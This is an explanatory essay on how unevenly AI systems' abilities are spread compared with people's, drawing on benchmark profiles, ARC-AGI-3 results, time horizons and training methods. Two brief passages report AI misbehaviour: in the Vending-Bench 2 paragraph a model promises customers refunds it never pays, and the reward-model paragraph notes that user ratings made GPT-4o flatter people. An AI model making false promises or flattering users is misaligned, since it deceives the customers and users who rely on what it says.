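Savants are people with a remarkable skill that contrasts sharply with their other abilities. Many are autistic. Estimates of the share of autistic people with such a skill range from about a tenth to more than a quarter, depending on the definition. Kim Peek, who was not autistic and partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books but needed help with everyday tasks such as dressing.

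Such cases are hard to explain if one resource limits all mental performance. They are easier to explain if a skill needs only a few of the processes that most tests share, or if one ability can develop without much help from the others. Savant skills tend to fall within a few areas, including music, drawing, arithmetic and naming the weekday of a given date.

Naming the weekday for a given date is easier than it sounds. There are only 14 possible yearly calendars, one for each starting weekday in ordinary years and in leap years, and from 1901 to 2099 they repeat every 28 years. Someone fascinated by dates could learn the patterns through practice. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, scanned a man with this skill who was not autistic. For nearby dates, which he had practised most, the busiest hubs in his brain were mainly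 in areas for vision and memory. For remote dates, they were mainly in frontal areas. Comparing levels of activity didn't reveal this difference. One person can't represent savants in general, but the result suggests that practice had replaced some of his calculation with memory.

### One person compared with the species

The general factor leaves room for large differences within one person. Suppose someone takes ten tests, and every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*. A general factor that accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance implies an *r* between 0.33 and 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between a person's best and worst results, in standard deviations, is

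3.08 × √(1 − *r*)

The 3.08 in the formula is the average gap, in standard deviations, between the best and worst of ten unrelated scores. The formula gives a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations, or 31 to 38 points on an IQ scale. Someone who is average overall would typically do better than about 85 to 89% of people on their best test and 11 to 15% on their worst. If a tenth of the variance on each test is measurement error, the gap in the underlying abilities is 1.8 to 2.3 standard deviations. On the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, a typical person would score roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across these tests.

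These differences are still small compared with the strengths and weaknesses that all people share. Suppose an ordinary person takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers and a gifted mental calculator takes three seconds. The gifted calculator is 20 times faster, but both are extremely slow compared with a processor that does two billion multiplications a second, which would complete 6 billion in those three seconds.

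The premise that brains are strong only where they have dedicated machinery is therefore about half right. People have far more evolved support for seeing than for programming, which is the best of Bostrom's three examples. His other two are less convincing, because engineering probably draws on an evolved sense of space and of how objects behave, and business strategy on an evolved ability to guess what other people will do. People can also become fluent at something evolution never prepared them for, such as reading, if they practise enough and the brain has suitable tissue.

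One person can practise only so many skills, so human societies divide up the work. A firm that needs software, a bridge and a business plan hires a programmer, an engineer and a business planner, who have each spent years in their own field. The average adult never learned to program, so outperforming the average adult at programming is a much lower standard for an AI system than outperforming the firm's programmer.

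## What tests show about the profiles of AI systems

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI systems with a well-educated adult rather than with specialists such as programmers. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

### Ten scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each total is the sum of scores on ten abilities, each worth ten points. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an extension of Carroll's hierarchy that most modern intelligence tests follow.

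| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability covers several narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for working out a rule from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for working out rules and the only point for adapting to feedback. The paper illustrates adaptation with a card-sorting test in which the player has to discover the rule. In memory retrieval, both models lost all four points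 for accuracy because they often made up facts.

No automatic test produces these scores. The paper describes each task and gives examples, and a person judges whether the model can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes refer to existing datasets, but usually treat a good result on one as necessary and not sufficient. They expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) cites 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the ten scores add up to.)

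GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but the gain was very uneven. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of those points, while three abilities did not improve. Some of the gain came from new kinds of input, since GPT-4 could not process sound.

Like clipped z-scores, the scale doesn't show how far ahead models are in their best subjects. Full marks require mastery of everything in the test, so an ordinary graduate would probably score below 100%, even though the scale describes that level as a "well-educated adult".

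Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would get 57 points out of 110, or 52%. If the total were a geometric mean, like Chen and colleagues' score for their automated researchers, both models would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, because a high total could hide a crippling weakness. The list of abilities is another choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an earlier list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, which a test of purely mental ability leaves out.

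Nobody seems to have published full scores for a newer model on this scale. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, who worked on the original paper, estimated a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028. After writing *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* with Laura Hiscott (2025), he said that newer models had made him more confident in that estimate.

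### Four axes and nine groups of people

Benchmarks with many recent models offer a more up-to-date comparison, but a single scale of ability can't account for the results. Most people solve nearly all abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but do about as well as guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a statistical model with four scales, or axes. It treats AI systems and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers in the same examination. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which set how much each ability counts. If *c* is the score a test-taker would get by guessing, the expected score is

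*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *b*

On a test with four options per question, *c*, the expected score from guessing, is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty has *s* = 0 and an expected score of 0.625, halfway between 0.25 and a perfect score of 1. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them together. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

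The lab named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI systems in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Questions in biology, chemistry and other sciences, and hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software repairs | About level with a skilled generalist |
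| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on leading systems |

The science result is less impressive than it sounds. Every AI model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, yet the 2023 models were plainly not better scientists than a committee of experts. On one set of chemistry questions, experts averaged 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab says such benchmarks mostly test recall of facts from a whole field, whereas a working chemist may know one part of it very well.

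The other results depend on very little data. The lab's table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. When the lab fitted its statistical model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. It therefore assumed that a new release in a family of AI models was probably better than the previous one, and that an expert was at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill. The second assumption is questionable for puzzles, since a chemist has no obvious advantage at spotting patterns in coloured grids.

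Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, AI systems were about to pass every human group on agentic work but were still below average adults on puzzles. Both placements fit the data equally well. The finding that AI systems are above people on scientific questions and below experts on puzzles therefore looks fairly secure for August 2026. Their position on agentic work is less certain and could be anywhere from the middle of the human range to near the top.

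### Matching a profile to a job

An employer can't easily use either comparison to decide which tasks to give a model. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to provide a more useful profile. They chose 18 basic capabilities involving memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social life.

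Knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of their jumps is of little use without knowing how high the bars were, and the same is true of an AI system's benchmark score. The researchers therefore had a language model rate how much each benchmark question demanded of each capability, from 0 for not needed to 5 for a level that only a small minority of people would have. They then estimated the level of demand at which each of six AI systems began to fail.

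A profile can reveal differences between two models with the same score. Suppose both get 80%, but one fails mainly on questions that require keeping track of many things, while the other fails unpredictably. An employer could give the first model short tasks and leave the long ones to people, but someone would have to check all of the second model's work.

Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. They combined the answers with the AI profiles to estimate how suitable each system was for each task. These estimates are only a first filter, because the method weights capabilities by importance without checking whether a system reaches the minimum a task requires. A system with excellent language skills could get a good overall score for a receptionist's job even if it recognised faces too poorly to do the job.

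The six systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, so they seem to have much the same strengths and weaknesses. Researchers who compare models only with one another could easily miss a weakness that all models share.

### How closely model scores agree

AI models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. (One paragraph of the analysis swaps the two correlations and counts 15 benchmarks.)

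Mixing old and new models inflates such correlations, though, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose that models take two tests whose average scores both rise by 10 points a year. Among models released at the same time, scores on each test vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and doing well on one has nothing to do with doing well on the other. For models released evenly over *T* years, the trend contributes a variance of (10*T*)²/12 to each test, and the correlation between the tests is

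[(10*T*)²/12] / [(10*T*)²/12 + 25]

The correlation between two tests is 0.92 over six years and 0.25 over one year. With four such tests, the first component would account for 94% of the variance in the six-year sample and 44% in the one-year sample. The skills are the same in both samples, which differ only in how many old models the researcher included.

Epoch AI's data have this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability and may rank differently on different tests.

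### One factor or several

The same caution applies to factor analyses such as the one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which found a general factor among 156 models. Kearns linked such a factor to model size, but also tried a statistical model that treated size as one influence on several separate capabilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and this model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on size and principal components.

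Krakauer tried to reduce the influence of time by dividing models into four periods and analysing each separately. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
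| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that general ability became less dominant after companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models might be especially good at problems that require a long search, while older models did best at recalling a wide range of facts.

Four models are far too few to establish this. By a rough calculation, the first component would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average even if four models had random scores on four tests, because there is so little data to fit. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample can't confirm a second factor. The tests may also have become too easy. If every leading model scores above 90%, the remaining differences may come mostly from luck or faulty questions, which would lower correlations even if the underlying abilities are closely related.

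In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found slightly better evidence of a second dimension in a larger set of scores. The first component explains about half the variance, and the second is only borderline significant when compared with random data. This second component is higher for models that are good at working through tasks with tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

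The large first component could come from one underlying ability, which the post calls a "deep" world, or from companies improving unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all, which it calls a "contingent" world. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. The second component is weak evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become equally exceptional at mathematics.

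A better test would use an unusual task that developers had not prepared for. If general ability predicted performance on it, that would support the deep explanation. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what companies include in their training data.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, tried to create tasks of this kind. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and use what they learned on one level to solve the next. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they need. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

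At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models usually identified what an action did but failed to work out how the game as a whole operated. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones such as *Tetris* or *Breakout*. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game by accident while acting on a false theory that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the second level because it kept acting on this theory.

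In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves, which requires the model to choose which notes to keep as it plays. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's own record of its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With this second harness, it also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

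Both scores are correct. The one from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other is closer to what a customer could get from Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. A harness can make a large difference to other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. With reasoning preserved and histories compressed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

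One of the clearest gaps between people and AI systems nearly closed in six months, at least for systems with suitable software around them. Under the four-axis model, AI systems would reach expert level on puzzles by spring 2027, but the model's data were complete just before Astra appeared, so that date may be too late. The games are much simpler than most real work because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

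Progress on a famous test can also make AI weaknesses in general seem to be disappearing faster than they are. People design tests such as ARC-AGI-3 around things that models do badly, which gives companies a strong reason to improve their models at those things. A weakness without a well-known test gets less attention, and nobody can track whether it is shrinking.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

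Time horizons can be used to compare AI performance on kinds of work that have quite different tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR compared several fields in July 2025, the best models had horizons of around an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and coding, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen.

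Horizons in both areas were growing quickly and at roughly similar rates. If two horizons differ by a factor of 30 and both double every four months, the lower one reaches the other's present level after about five doublings, or 20 months, but the ratio between them stays the same. A user might think the gap is closing because tasks that were once out of reach become possible, even though the profile is as uneven as before. METR also found much slower growth for Tesla's self-driving software.

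These levels are now well out of date, and newer horizons come mostly from software work. Mineault and colleagues compare GPT-4's horizon of four minutes with 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. They also measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer by dividing the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time.

If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon (the task lengths at which it succeeds 80% and 50% of the time) would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer than the 50% horizon. On a task ten times as long as that horizon, the chance of success would be 0.1% with constant risk, 3% for the models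 and 21% for people. These percentages assume a Weibull curve, a common way of extending the constant-risk calculation. Another curve would give different percentages, but people are much more likely than the models to complete a task far beyond their usual range.

Mineault and colleagues think this is because people notice when something is going wrong and change their approach. In one of their examples, Claude Code repeatedly built a chess-training program with impossible positions, although it had already loaded software that could have checked them. The ratio has hardly changed since GPT-4. Models can now do much longer tasks because they make fewer mistakes, but there is little sign that they have become more like people at recovering from mistakes.

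### Uneven compared with people, similar to one another

Abilities can improve together and still have large gaps between them. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, which suggests a general improvement. Yet the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, because some abilities improved greatly and others not at all.

If hundreds of AI models have similar designs and training text, they will tend to have similar weaknesses, and a newer model will usually beat an older one on most tests. Factor analysis leaves out these shared weaknesses, so a large first component is good evidence only that a better model will do better on other tests of the same kinds. An employer can learn very little from it about whether a model can replace a person whose job needs many different abilities.

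Neither kind of evidence covers abilities that nobody tests. The four-axis model has no axis for getting on with colleagues or learning a job over several months. Testing these abilities might reveal new human strengths, or show that AI systems are better at them than people expect.

### Whether human tests work on machines

The same score on a human intelligence test can mean different things for a person and an AI model. Psychologists can use a short vocabulary test to estimate a person's general ability, because people who learn more words than others in the same environment usually do well on other mental tests too. A language model has read far more than any person, so its vocabulary is a much weaker indicator of its other abilities.

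Prunty and colleagues add that tests designed for humans are usually small and may have appeared in a model's training text. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs because it has seen hundreds of similar stories, then fail when the same problem takes a different form. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this by rewording the questions or using new ones.

Even when a test uses new questions, the same score can mean different things for people and models, because they may find different parts of the task hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and have to remember where they have looked. The 11 human participants scored 90% on average, and 98% when they could see a record of their moves. The models had this record from the start, yet several scored close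 to zero on a harder version that used only images. GPT-5's score in one version rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers described the same information in words. People had trouble remembering their moves, while the models had trouble using information they had been given, so a low score would be a sign of poor memory only in a person.

Changing the format can even reverse whether people or models do better on a test. The same study used pattern-completion puzzles. People averaged 81% on an existing set of picture puzzles and about 44% on a different set made of letters and symbols. Models generally did better with text. The choice of format therefore favors one side in any comparison of people and models on this ability.

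Psychologists call a test invariant across two groups if the same score reflects the same ability in both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that standard procedures for giving and marking a human test don't establish invariance between humans and machines. These procedures ensure only that another researcher could repeat the test in the same way.

A test might still predict what a model will do, even if nobody is sure which ability it measures. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Researchers would have to show that scores predict performance on the intended tasks for models that weren't used to develop the prediction. The paper cites a study that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on related tasks. The two rankings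 didn't match, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions.

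## Whether every capability can be raised to the same level

The last software advantage Bostrom lists is that a mind's weak areas could be removed. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he argues that an artificial mind would have big advantages over human minds if it had support for engineering, computer programming and business strategy like the dedicated brain circuits that make seeing feel effortless.

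He doesn't explain how anyone would build this support, and he doesn't claim that every field could have it. The conclusion that machines will overtake people in all mental work depends on that stronger claim.

### What it means to raise everything

People could mean several things by a uniform rise. Suppose the average person scores 100 on each of three skills.

| | Coding | Vision | Long-term memory |
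|---|---|---|---|
| Starting profile | 150 | 80 | 20 |
| Every skill improves | 400 | 95 | 25 |
| Every skill passes the human level | 400 | 130 | 105 |
| All skills become equally strong | 130 | 130 | 130 |

The argument that machines will overtake people at everything requires every skill to pass the human level, not just improve. A system whose memory improves but stays below that level may still need a person to remember things for it. The skills don't have to be equally strong. If the average person scores 100 on each of three tests, a system that scores 400, 130 and 105 is better at all three, though its abilities are very uneven. Equal strength is also hard to define, because test scores have no fixed unit.

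The useful meaning of a uniform rise is therefore that every capability reaches at least a stated level, such as the average adult's or the best specialist's.

In *The Shape of AI* on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick argues that some gaps in AI ability may not close, because language models don't permanently learn from new tasks and companies may find this harder to fix than they expect. He is responding to a popular picture by Tomas Pueyo, in which human ability stays mostly fixed while AI ability grows outward until AI beats people even at the things AI does worst.

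### Five ways to raise a skill

The broadest way to raise an AI system's capabilities is to train a larger model on more text. Developers have little control over which skills improve, and skills that rarely appear in writing probably improve least.

Developers can also add training data for one field, such as solved chemistry problems or recordings of people using a spreadsheet. The model then learns to produce similar work. This is more targeted, but somebody has to find or make good examples.

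With verifiable rewards, the model produces its own examples. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, describe in its simplest form. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward, *r*. The software then subtracts the group's average reward:

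advantage = *r* − average *r* in the group

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success would get all eight wrong 92% of the time. This is why reinforcement learning works best on skills that a model already partly has. Wu and colleagues found a related limit in models they trained on five fields together. These models were more accurate than the original model on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the original solved about as many problems as they did.

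*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes checkers that use exact matching for problems with one definite answer and test runs for computer code. For answers that can be phrased in many ways, it uses a reward model, a second network that learns to judge them. One kind of reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one was better. If it scores the two answers *a* and *b*, it predicts that the first is better with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))), which is 73% when the first answer scores one point higher.

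A fourth method is to give the network specialised parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured which experts the router favoured in nine fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, and found little specialisation by field in three open models. The overlap between two fields is the number of experts they share divided by the total number they use between them, so two fields that each rely on eight experts and share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap in each model was about 0.87. A shared core seemed to handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handled knowledge of particular subjects.

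The overlap may be somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers usually recorded the router's choice at the last token of a multiple-choice question, where the task may be similar in every subject. Developers can also encourage specialisation. *EMO* (2026) describes a model whose router picks a group of experts for a whole document and uses only that group. Because a document usually stays on one subject, the groups specialise by subject without anyone labelling the text.

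Finally, a model can pass part of a task to another program, such as a calculator or a structural simulation. The model writes a request in a set format, and the program runs it and returns the result to the model's context. The system gains the skill without any change to the model's weights.

### Which methods provide dedicated machinery

External tools are the clearest case of dedicated machinery. A chess engine does one thing extremely well without help from the language model. But the model has to notice that it needs a tool, choose the right one and give it the right input, whereas the brain's visual circuits deliver their results automatically. Claude Code, for example, never used the software that could have detected its impossible chess positions. People can use most of these tools too, so a tool gives a model an advantage only if the model uses it faster or better than they do.

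Extra data and verifiable rewards are more like practice, in that they improve a skill by changing weights that other skills also use, somewhat as learning to read changes brain tissue that already served vision. Scaling up general training adds no dedicated machinery, although specialised circuits may form in the network during training.

Developers sometimes train specialist models only as a step towards a single general model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, first on data from each field and then with rewards. It then combined their skills in one set of weights by training a single model to match them all. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the single model writes an answer and a specialist supplies its own probabilities for each next token.

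### Four fields and how quickly they can be checked

Fields differ in how long it takes to find out whether an answer was good. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. The model made eight attempts at each problem on each of 15 passes, so even this small experiment needed 600,000 checks. The times in the next table are illustrative round numbers.

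| Field | Possible check | Time for one check | Time for 600,000 checks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Compare with a known answer | 1 millisecond | 10 minutes |
| Software engineering | Run a set of tests | 1 second | 1 week |
| Physical engineering | Run a detailed simulation | 2 hours | 137 years |
| Business strategy | Follow a plan and see the result | 1 year | 600,000 years |

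Ten thousand computers could finish the engineering simulations in five days. No similar solution exists for business strategy, because nobody can start 600,000 companies to test one model's plans.

AI systems have used more specialized machinery for visual perception than for the other three capabilities. Early image networks used convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize edges separately in each place. In 2020 Google researchers tested a design without this built-in assumption. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. Language models that accept pictures usually still have a separate vision encoder, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers.

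This support hasn't made vision a particular strength. *BabyVision*, a test from January 2026, has 388 questions on basic visual skills for which language is little help. Adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, below six-year-old children, even though it had a component built for vision. Newer models have probably improved a good deal, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

Software engineering shows the opposite pattern. Models can learn from enormous amounts of public code and from tests that run in seconds, although they have no built-in programming module comparable to a vision encoder. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, rewards for working code raised two small models' scores on recent programming problems by four to eight percentage points. Leading models' time horizons on software tasks have also grown from minutes to many hours. However, software that passes its tests may still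 be poor, because tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

Results in physical engineering are scarcer and mostly concern parts of a design that a computer can check. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future Google chip. Engineers could confirm before manufacture that the new circuit still gave correct results. *EngDesign*, a benchmark from the same year, uses simulations to test designs in nine fields, including structures, robotics and analog circuits. A simulation can show that a bracket will bend too far under a given load, but it is less likely to show that a mechanic can't reach the bolt unless the model accounts for maintenance access.

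*Vending-Bench 2* is probably the closest thing to a test of business strategy. A model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. That is rapid improvement, but Andon Labs, which built the test, estimated that a good strategy could earn more than $60,000. Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it never paid, which helps in a simulation that counts only money but would be a poor strategy for a company that wanted its customers to return. Running a vending machine is also much simpler than deciding whether to enter a new market.

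These four cases give little support to Bostrom's emphasis on dedicated machinery, since programming improved quickly without it and vision lagged despite having it. The supply of examples and how quickly results can be checked seem to matter more, although four fields are too few to separate these effects from the effect of how much effort companies put into each field.

### When feedback or data are poor

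Training can still get some feedback in fields without quick, definite answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics and on ordinary chat requests, with rewards from either an automatic check or a reward model. Open-ended skills improved only with a reward model, while the automatic check soon stopped helping. Training on chat requests with a reward model also improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with automatic checks did.

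Lack of a verifiable reward therefore doesn't prevent improvement, at least in the small models and single-answer tasks of that study. But a reward model learns to predict people's judgments, which may be wrong. A panel of managers could rate a thousand business plans in a week, but if they prefer confident plans to sound ones, a model trained on their ratings will learn to sound confident. OpenAI had a similar problem when user ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

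Scarce data is a separate difficulty. Mineault and colleagues argue that AI progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Some mental processes leave few traces online. Text records people's conclusions much better than the thinking that led to them, and people rarely write down how they noticed that they were confused. An insight happens only once, and many social interactions take place in private.

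Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information through eye-tracking, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity measured during complex tasks. They cite studies in which training audio and video models on brain activity improved the models' performance on tasks involving meaning and social understanding. But large collections of brain data mostly cover vision and language, which AI systems already handle comparatively well. Practice in a simulator can also replace human data, as it has in chess, but building a simulator of office politics would require much of the missing knowledge.

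### Whether training in mathematics improves anything else

Developers can't count on training a model in fields where answers can be checked reliably to raise its skills in other fields. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains hadn't transferred to other fields.

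They then trained copies of one model with 14 billion weights on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Type of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
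| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 on other reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. Imitation badly hurt performance on tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved it. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model less.

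Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to finish an answer and put it in the expected form. The starting model had learned to continue text but had little training in answering questions, and its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A clearer sign comes from Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the starting model scored about 10% on a four-option science test on which guessing would give 25%. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which reports that training on games improved algebra, also describes an early jump in rewards as the model learned the required format.

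Wu and colleagues' experiments avoid much of this problem because they started with models that could already follow instructions. Training on mathematics raised scores on a hard science test by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. Training on mathematics, science or code improved performance in the other two. Instruction following and the use of office software had little connection with those fields, and training in instruction following sometimes made a model worse at using tools.

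Training on logic puzzles transfers less predictably to other skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that it often helps mathematics but has inconsistent effects on coding. In Yang and colleagues' study, training on logic raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while training on mathematics raised it only to 30%. They suspect that training in one field helps most in other fields that the model's original training text covered well, because it mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

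The Yale Review reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The experiments suggest that improving a model's mathematics won't by itself raise every other skill to a high level, but they don't compare models with people, who also often transfer skills poorly.

### Interference between skills

Training a model in one field can also lower its performance in another. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on the science test after training on science. When they trained it further on mathematics, its science score fell to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. Training on mathematics first and science second gave a science score of 40.8%.

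Training on a mix of problems avoided most of the damage. A single model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4%, 40.0% and 95.4% in those subjects, while separate specialists scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1%. The mixed model beat the science and logic specialists and scored slightly below the mathematics specialist.

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining skills from five fields in one model: training on a mixture of the fields, merging the weights of five specialist models, and distilling the specialists into one student model. The choice of method mattered more for some fields than others. On the smaller of the two models they tested, the methods' average scores differed by only 1.4 points. The merged model scored 61.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 58.4% for the mathematics specialist. But on a test of following unusual instructions, the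 specialist scored 49.0%, the distilled model 47.3%, the merged model 41.0% and the mixed model 39.8%. Related fields can benefit from being combined in one model, while an unrelated field may need extra measures to preserve its performance.

A model that has all the separate skills may still do poorly on work that combines them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled teacher models with different strengths into one student model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the student improved on every separate test of coding and of reading long documents, but on coding problems that required reading long documents, it did no better than before training. Across three such combinations, the student scored 18 to 24% below the best teachers.

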